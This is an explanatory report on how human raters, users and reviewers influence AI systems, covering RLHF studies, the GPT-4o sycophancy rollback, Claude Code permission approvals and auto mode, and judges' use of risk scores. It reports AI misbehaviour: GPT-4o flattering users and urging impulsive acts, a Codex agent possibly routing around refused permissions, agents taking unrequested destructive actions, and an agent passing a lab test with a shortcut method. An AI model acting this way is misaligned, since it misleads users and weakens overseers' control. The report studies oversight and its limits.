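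The models behaved differently depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Those trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Each difference was statistically significant, though a user might not notice it. Training on one group's toxicity ratings did not measurably change emotional awareness, nor did training on its emotional awareness ratings measurably change toxicity, which suggests that the models learned something specific to each type of rating.

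GPT-4o-mini, another language model, did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Its scores show that the models differed, but a conservative might not agree about which model was more emotionally aware. Raters within each group also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. So each model learned from an average of conflicting judgements, and an individual woman's ratings may have been closer to the average man's than to the average woman's.

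Each participant rated only five answers, so men and women probably rated partly different answers, which could explain some of the difference between the models. Repeating the training with seven base models does not rule this out if all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. A stricter test would have both groups rate the same answers.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, asked whether a more representative group of raters produces a model closer to public values. They used the conversations and scores from PRISM, and drew a panel of 145 raters by a lottery with quotas, like those used to choose citizens' assemblies. The panel matched the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes on the panel's preferences alone, and others on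 all the raters' preferences.

They also tried keeping all the raters but weighting each by her chance of being on the panel. A rater with a 50% chance then counts five times as much as one with a 10% chance. If π_i is rater i's chance of selection, L_i her average loss and k the size of the panel, the training minimises

(1/k) Σ π_i L_i

Sana and colleagues prove that this equals the average loss over all the panels that the lottery could have drawn.

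A separate, representative panel of Americans, rather than any of the models' developers, wrote the 75 principles used to judge the models. The model trained on the panel of raters, roughly a tenth of the full pool, came first under all six methods of combining the rankings. The weighted version also beat the one trained on everyone equally. The differences grew with model size.

However, the comparison changes more than the raters' judgements. PRISM participants started their own conversations, so choosing different raters also changed the topics in the training data. The panel also included raters from several countries, as long as they fitted the American quotas. Sana and colleagues counted even a one-point difference on a 100-point slider as a preference, although the same person's scores for identical answers could differ by far more. Their result is good evidence that the choice of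 raters affects the model, but the experiment by Ali and colleagues better isolates the effect of the raters' judgements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These experiments used relatively small models that nobody relied on. In April 2025, users' ratings helped change ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the updated version within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, such as better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

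This can happen without anyone changing their mind. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 1 point higher than a frank one on users' clicks and 0.5 points lower on the main signal. If clicks have a weight of 20% and the main signal 80%, the flattering answer loses by 0.2 points. If the weights are 40% and 60%, it wins by 0.1 points.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that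 the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The testers' preference did not stop the release. The users' clicks had a lot of influence, but a click records only a reaction to one answer. Someone might click thumbs-up when a chatbot praises her business plan and still want an assistant that would tell her about a flaw. Nobody asked her which kind of assistant she wanted, so her click is weak evidence of what she would prefer on reflection. This is the same gap as between actual and considered approval in Christiano's proposal.

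OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people tire of, but it may not catch flattery they keep enjoying while it leads them into bad decisions.

The episode doesn't prove that users, on reflection, preferred a franker model. The people who complained may not have been the people who clicked thumbs-up, and neither account reports asking the same users again. The episode also doesn't show how much the clicks contributed, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought several changes may have played a part. OpenAI then promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. If it keeps this promise, the next tester who thinks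 a model feels wrong may be able to stop its release.

### Developers, AI raters and automatic checks

OpenAI's account of the episode also shows that people's ratings are one of many signals the company uses. It scores answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its own rules and popular with users, among other things. Its developers choose these signals and decide how much each one counts.

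Developers also tell raters what to prefer. Lambert describes the instructions developers agree on with a data vendor as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities. If a rater follows an instruction to mark down flattery, her label expresses the developer's preference at least as much as her own. She still has some influence, because she decides what counts as flattery. But replacing her with another careful rater might have much less effect than rewriting the instructions, which could change thousands of labels.

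After the ratings come in, developers decide how to process them. Ali and colleagues varied this too, and their results allow a comparison with the effect of changing the raters:

| What changed | Further fall in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 4.4 |
| All ratings instead of the majority's verdict on each answer | 8.4 |
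| All ratings instead of only those where raters agreed | 20.3 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the effect may come from having more data, because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so keeping only the unanimous ones discards most of the ratings. But the amount of data can't explain the whole effect, because averaging the ratings reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one value per answer, as a majority vote does. A developer who takes a majority vote may therefore reduce raters' influence more than one who replaces half of the raters.

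*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measured how closely different reward models matched the opinions of various social groups. The closeness of the match depended more on the model than on the group, although the models consistently matched some groups better than others.

In many cases no person rates the answers. Lambert reports that teams new to RLHF often avoid the cost of human ratings by having an AI model compare the answers, or by using a reward model that someone else has trained. Where a computer can check the answer, developers need neither a human nor an AI rater. In one of Lambert's examples, a correct solution to a mathematics problem can serve as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. In the other, the request is for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", and a program can check the first letters but not the quality of the poem.

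Human preferences can still enter through the principles that people write for an AI rater to apply. Researchers can test this influence by changing a principle and seeing whether the trained model changes. How faithfully the AI rater applies the principles also matters. Wu notes that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of AI ratings, went unnoticed until months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

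AI raters do not always stand by their judgements either. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu correctly stated their choice but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Developers collecting labels don't normally argue with the rater, but this weakness would matter if the answers being rated included arguments in their own favour.

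Lambert, describing the field as of 2026, says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. OpenAI's 2025 account of its training lists kinds of reward signal but gives neither their weights nor the share that depends on human raters. Lambert also says that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that developers now also use people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what the models can do. People who write prompts influence which subjects a model trains on, even if they never say which answers they prefer.

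### The public consultation on OpenAI's Model Spec

If written rules affect a model's behavior more than individual ratings do, people outside an AI company might have more influence by helping to change the rules. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior as the Model Spec, which it describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

In 2025, OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), participants each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best response, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared the rankings.

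People agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% doesn't quite measure public support for the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data related to human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affected how it interpreted the rules. People might have agreed with the model about as often even if the Spec had been slightly different.

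People's agreement with the Spec is also not evidence that they influenced it, because OpenAI would have kept those rules anyway. The consultation could change the Spec only where people disagreed with it. For those cases, a researcher and an automated procedure each drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and risks that a participant looking at single answers might not have considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI says it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

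LLMBase, a website that covered the results, reports that OpenAI adopted a proposal to clarify its rules on political content, but not proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences. Participants therefore had some influence, but OpenAI made the final decision and was more willing to clarify a rule than to reverse one.

OpenAI did not show participants the final changes it proposed based on their rankings, so it can't be sure they would have endorsed them. The researcher who drafted changes by hand inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated procedure missed this. The inference may well be right, but only the participants could have confirmed it.

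A new sentence in the Spec also has to affect training before it changes what ChatGPT does. OpenAI could test whether the consultation changed ChatGPT's behavior by giving the prompts on which people disagreed with the old rules to models trained before and after the change. It could then ask the same participants which answers they prefer.

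## What do approvals of AI agents' actions show?

Raters influence a chatbot only when its maker next trains it, but a developer using a coding agent can influence it immediately. A coding agent is an AI system that works on a software project by reading files, editing code and running commands on the developer's computer. For example, an agent investigating why a test fails might read the relevant files, then ask the developer for permission to run a command. The command runs only if she agrees. Anthropic has published figures on how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, refuse such requests.

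### Ways to approve, reject and interrupt

Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Its users had several ways to answer the question or avoid it:

- They could approve or reject the single action in front of them.
- They could pre-approve a kind of action, either by writing a rule (for example, that the agent may always run code formatters) or by clicking "don't ask again".
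- They could switch off the prompts altogether.
- They could have the agent propose a plan first, and approve or reject that.
- They could interrupt the agent while it worked.

When a user pre-approves actions, the agent carries them out without asking her each time, unless she interrupts it. Her influence over these actions comes mainly from how she worded the pre-approval rule.

Users who are asked to approve an agent's action often see very little about it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but the script it runs can contain anything, so a user who approves it without opening the script has no view about what it will do. The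 same paper analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Because the sample includes only reports of trouble, it doesn't show how often such approvals go wrong.

Refusing an agent's request blocks that action, but the agent may still reach the same outcome another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals or had found a way around them. Part of the difficulty is that a refusal is ambiguous.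 Someone who won't let an agent open a password file may want it to avoid only that file, or to avoid anything that needs the password.

### Approval rates for commands and plans

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every action if nearly every action were safe.

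It is also unclear why the rate rose. Users may have paid less attention, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands that they objected to. The mix of prompts probably changed too, because users were pre-approving more actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many rules were broad. Some allowed any command, and far more allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% excludes all these pre-approved actions because it covers only the prompts that users still saw.

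The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve whatever appears. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, so users can usually tell whether it fits what they wanted. Plans also come up less often than commands and contain more to disagree with. But the gap doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans, because plans may be wrong more often, and people who ask for a plan probably want a say in it. A rejected plan may also need only a small revision. Still, the 39% rejection rate shows that users often have a view about the direction of the work and act on it.

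### The planted-command study

Anthropic ran a planted-error test to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%).

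Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

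If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, 943 would have been stopped instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not a useful backup, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%.

The 13.6% may not describe developers at work. The testers had no stake in the code and worked in an environment set up for the study, so a tester who noticed a command that would wipe a database might have let it through because it could do no harm there. Some of Wu's raters similarly noticed that their choices had been swapped and didn't report it. Being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual, but probably not enough to offset their lack of a stake. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it built auto mode to block "clearly dangerous"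 commands. An independent test with developers' own projects might give a much higher figure for people, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match 89%.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary commands, which we would need to calculate their d′, the measure of how well someone tells bad outputs from good ones. As an illustration, one can borrow the 3% rejection rate of real Claude Code users:

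d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

This would make them almost identical to the weak overseer in the off-switch example, who was very reluctant to object and was worth asking only when the stakes fell within a limited range.

But the two rates come from different people doing different work. Real users refuse commands on their own projects for many reasons, such as preferring another tool, and a few of the commands they refuse are dangerous. The testers had no projects of their own to protect and may have refused ordinary commands more or less often than real users do. If they refused 1% of ordinary commands, d′ would be about 1.2, but if they refused 10%, it would be about 0.2.

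### Habituation and rare dangers

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Still, one would expect a decline, because research on security warnings has found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation.

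Rarity separately makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Part of the reason is that, as in the benefits office, a reviewer who expects nearly everything to be in order needs stronger evidence before she objects.

How reluctant a reviewer should be to refuse a command also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that an ideal reviewer has a d′ of 2. If she considers a needless refusal as bad as a missed danger, she catches only about 10% of the dangerous commands. If she considers a missed danger 99 times worse, she catches 84%. Deleting a company's database does far more than 99 times the damage of a needless refusal. So people who are reluctant to refuse because dangerous commands are rare are probably making a mistake, even if they are right to expect the next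 command to be safe.

The drop from 17% to 5% could reflect either habituation or rarity, which call for different remedies. If the testers kept refusing 3% of ordinary commands, their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of command apart, fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. That would mean they had largely stopped reading. If that rate instead fell to 0.5%, their d′ stayed the same, and they had only become more reluctant to object.

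*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants who had to decide on each action stopped 60% of the seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, while still letting most of the necessary work through. Overreach was more common than in Anthropic's study, making up over a third of the actions, and the list was short, so rarity and habituation had little chance to affect participants' decisions. The actions and the way participants saw them also differed between the studies, so one can't attribute the whole gap to these two causes. But the experiment does show that people asked to approve an agent's actions can make real judgements about them.

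It also tested pre-approval, in which another group first wrote rules for which actions the agent could take by itself. In the first round of recruitment, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on each action. A rule written in advance may express a more considered preference than a hurried decision, but its writer has to foresee what the agent will do.

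### What developers say about their approvals

Anthropic's figures come from one company and one product. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most used agents from several companies, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

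Developers who reviewed agents' code closely were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

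Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes, were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action, such as changes to production settings, without checking closely. This may be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs, or because a diff gives developers something concrete to judge.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of those who answered the questions on permissions believed they read requests carefully (people could choose more than one answer). 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed their deadlines and the number of requests. One had worried about permissions at first, then noticed the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

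Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers of permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. They are right, and this matters for systems that use past approvals to learn which requests to grant in future. A user may approve 50 requests because she wants such actions to go ahead, because she trusts the agent, or because she is short of time. She would give the same answer after thinking about it only in the first case.

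But the surveys also found firm preferences. In Salerno's survey, 62% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of their computer. Over three-quarters said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People may not notice when a request crosses one of these lines, and so fail to act on a preference they do hold. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people who approve by reflex may not know how often they do it.

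### Reviewing the code instead of the commands

Developers can also review the code after the agent writes it. On many projects, this gives them a second chance to reject the agent's work, because a change becomes part of the shared code only after someone approves a "pull request" that contains it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount that agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

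The studies of reviewers' behaviour that Salerno and colleagues summarise give mixed results. In one, projects accepted pull requests faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, when AI had written part of them than when people had written them alone. Reviewers may have looked less closely, or the changes may have been simpler. In another, which tracked eye movements, reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. However, a study of 600 rejected pull requests from agents, which Wu and colleagues cite, found that people had turned some down because the agent misunderstood the task or added features nobody wanted. In those cases, the reviewers' opinions about the code kept it out of the project.

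Reviewers who can't read everything look for shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Such a developer's verdict depends on the test result, and it reflects her own judgement only if she wrote the tests or chose what they should cover.

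Passi later saw how this can fail during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed scientists testing how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had data on the movements of a group of fruit flies while a light went on and off. It had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the group. The agent's final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so it passed.

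When the scientists reviewed the agent's work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, but the same method could have given a badly wrong answer with another set of flies, without the agent running any command that looked dangerous. Approving each command, checking the result and running a test would all have missed the problem. The scientists caught it because they knew how the analysis should be done and took the time to trace the steps.

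Such tracing is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Passi and Singh argue that oversight becomes nominal when users have an approval prompt or a pause button but don't know or see enough to use it well. Their fieldwork supports this for scientific analysis, where a bad method can produce a number that looks correct. But it covers one laboratory that was looking for failures, so it can't show how common they are.

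### Steering while the agent works

The evidence so far suggests that most users have little influence over an agent's individual actions through approvals, but users also interrupt agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

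Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this interpretation, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start than those who gave up after ten. It is also unclear whether the interruptions make up for the lost approvals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

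At an interruption rate of 9% per turn, users would interrupt at least once in about 31% of four-turn sessions, assuming turns are independent. At 5% per turn, they would do so in about 19%. Not every interruption is a correction. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

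Developers give similar reasons when asked. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervene when the agent misunderstands the task or goes in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changes more than they requested. Only 34% named risky or destructive commands. This may explain why people seem much better at rejecting plans than at rejecting dangerous commands. They mainly check whether the agent is doing what they asked, and a dangerous command can appear to serve the task.

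Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tried to measure who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. An AI model read about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

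The 20% is a useful correction to the approval figures. When a user answers every prompt, no command runs without her approval, but the agent chose nearly all of the commands she accepted. The 70% is the best evidence that people steer these systems, because different instructions would have produced a different program. Its precision is doubtful, since logs can confirm that the agent edited a file but don't record whose idea the edit was, and a model had to infer that from the conversation. The result could change a good deal depending on whether the model credits Claude or the user with a plan that Claude drafted and the user accepted with a "yes". The study also left out sessions in which the agent ran without a user present, where people presumably decide less.

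Sessions also tend to end better when users know more about the task. In the same study, a model rated each user's expertise in the task. Sessions with novices ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached that standard of success 4% of the time and experts 15%. These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work. They suggest that a knowledgeable user's directions improve the output, but the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude, and users might correct it more in sessions that were going well for other reasons.

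How much autonomy people prefer to give AI agents seems to depend more on the person than on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. A developer who closely watches an agent writing tests is therefore likely to watch it closely when it writes documentation too. This consistency looks like a settled preference, although some people may just tend to pick high or low numbers on any scale.

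### Automated approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Most actions no longer need the user's approval. Auto mode reviews the riskier ones, and when it blocks one, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

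The change respected users' preferences more when they had recorded them. Users who had never chosen a default got a notice and were moved to auto mode. Those who had chosen a different default might see a single prompt asking whether to switch, and nothing changed for those whose default was pinned. Everyone could still switch back. Some users who had never chosen a default may have liked approving each action, but staying with the old default is no better evidence of a preference than their approvals were. The number who switched back after trying auto mode would be better evidence.

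Auto mode also overrides some preferences that users did record. Narrow rules, such as one that allows code formatters, still apply. But auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because the agent could use them to bypass the check. For example, a rule allowing every Python script has no effect in auto mode. Anthropic thinks many people wrote such rules for convenience. That is plausible, but the company still decided which of the users' written instructions to treat as real preferences. Users also cannot approve sending their code or passwords to an outside destination in auto mode if the check classes this as a leak. They have to switch modes or run the command themselves.

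To justify the change, Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is closer to real work than the study with paid testers, but a model did the grading and users had chosen their own mode. It also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurs in either mode overall. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent can run longer without waiting for approval. Even so, its engineers accept that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and the company still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

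In auto mode, the model compares each action with the user's messages, so her preferences affect individual actions mainly through what she has written. If she asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), the model should block a mass deletion on a shared server, since she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. This can protect her intentions better than a prompt that she would have clicked through, but only if the model interprets her messages correctly. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, the check missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In some, it had treated her approval of one action as permission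 for a similar one later.

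## Do professionals who supervise algorithms change the decisions?

Judges, social workers, recruiters and doctors use algorithms to make decisions about other people, whereas developers who approve a coding agent's commands are usually looking after their own projects. Many of these professionals learned to make their decisions without an algorithm. Some accept whatever the system proposes. Others correct real errors, and still others change decisions often but make them worse, sometimes by adding their own bias.

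### Judges and risk scores

In many American courts, judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a trial of one such score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score is based on the defendant's age and criminal history, and a formula turns it into a recommendation to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The trial covered 1,891 cases and randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. Because the researchers had the recommendation for every case, they could also measure how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation the judge had not seen.

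| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required no cash, against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash, against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge reached the recommended decision 75.5% of the time when shown the recommendation and nearly 70% of the time when not. Showing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that judges in this trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time. "Followed" is misleading because it suggests deference, when most of that agreement would have occurred anyway.

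The judge influenced the outcomes far more than the score did. Even when the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, about a quarter of the final decisions differed from it. The algorithm would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, but the judge required it in about a quarter, whether or not the judge saw the recommendation.

It is harder to find out whether these departures were improvements. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: requiring no cash from someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because nobody knows what the defendant would have done. But the researchers could still compare the two groups. If "good" means that a defendant would behave well without cash bail, then

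P(needless bail) = P(good) − P(no bail and good)

The last term is observable. P(good) is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so subtracting one group's rate of needless bail from the other's cancels it out.

The judge made about as many mistakes with the recommendation as without it. The algorithm alone would have made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime, and it would have imposed needless bail more often. But the trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out in their own study of child protection. The analysis also counts both kinds of mistake equally, and a judge who cared more about preventing crime might weigh them differently.

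A better algorithm might also have outperformed the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning to predict defendants' behaviour. Kleinberg's team found that judges released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

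### Which departures from a score help

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain how a judge can do either better or worse than an algorithm by comparing what goes into their predictions:

algorithm's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. U stands for relevant facts missing from the algorithm's data, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for irrelevant influences, such as the judge's fatigue. A judge's departure from the score tends to help if the missing facts (U) prompted it and to do harm if irrelevant influences (ε) did.

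In a study of 62 judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about one in ten made better decisions than the algorithm when overriding it, while most of the others' overrides were no better than random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. Both groups acted on their preferences, but only the more successful judges made decisions more accurate by doing so.

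Professionals can also override an algorithm more often for some social groups than for others. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's use of a risk score in sentencing and found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges departed from its advice. Departures tended to lengthen the sentences of Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges' bias against members of groups other than their own may explain this, but judges may have been responding to something else that the researchers did not observe.

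None of this looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and the score's influence in Virginia declined over time.

### Child protection

Social workers in child protection often have only minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county where teams of about five workers make these decisions. For a random set of reported families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Workers didn't have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

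Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. Workers didn't investigate high-scoring children more often, so the improvement didn't come from obeying the score. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, workers were freer to consider whether the family's circumstances had changed.

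The 21% measures how much the score helped the workers, but not how much they improved on what the algorithm would have done alone. Letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed and concluded that workers with the score probably did better. This conclusion is less certain than the 21% because it depends on the assumptions behind the estimates.

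Their estimates also suggest that the workers and the algorithm corrected each other's biases. Workers investigated Hispanic and low-income children at less disproportionate rates than the algorithm alone would have. The score seems to have led workers to investigate fewer low-risk Black children, whom they had been investigating at unusually high rates. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so Grimon and Mills advise caution about this result.

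An earlier software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what workers do when a score is wrong. The county's tool scored each report from 1 to 20, but for a time it misread some of its inputs as zero, so workers saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

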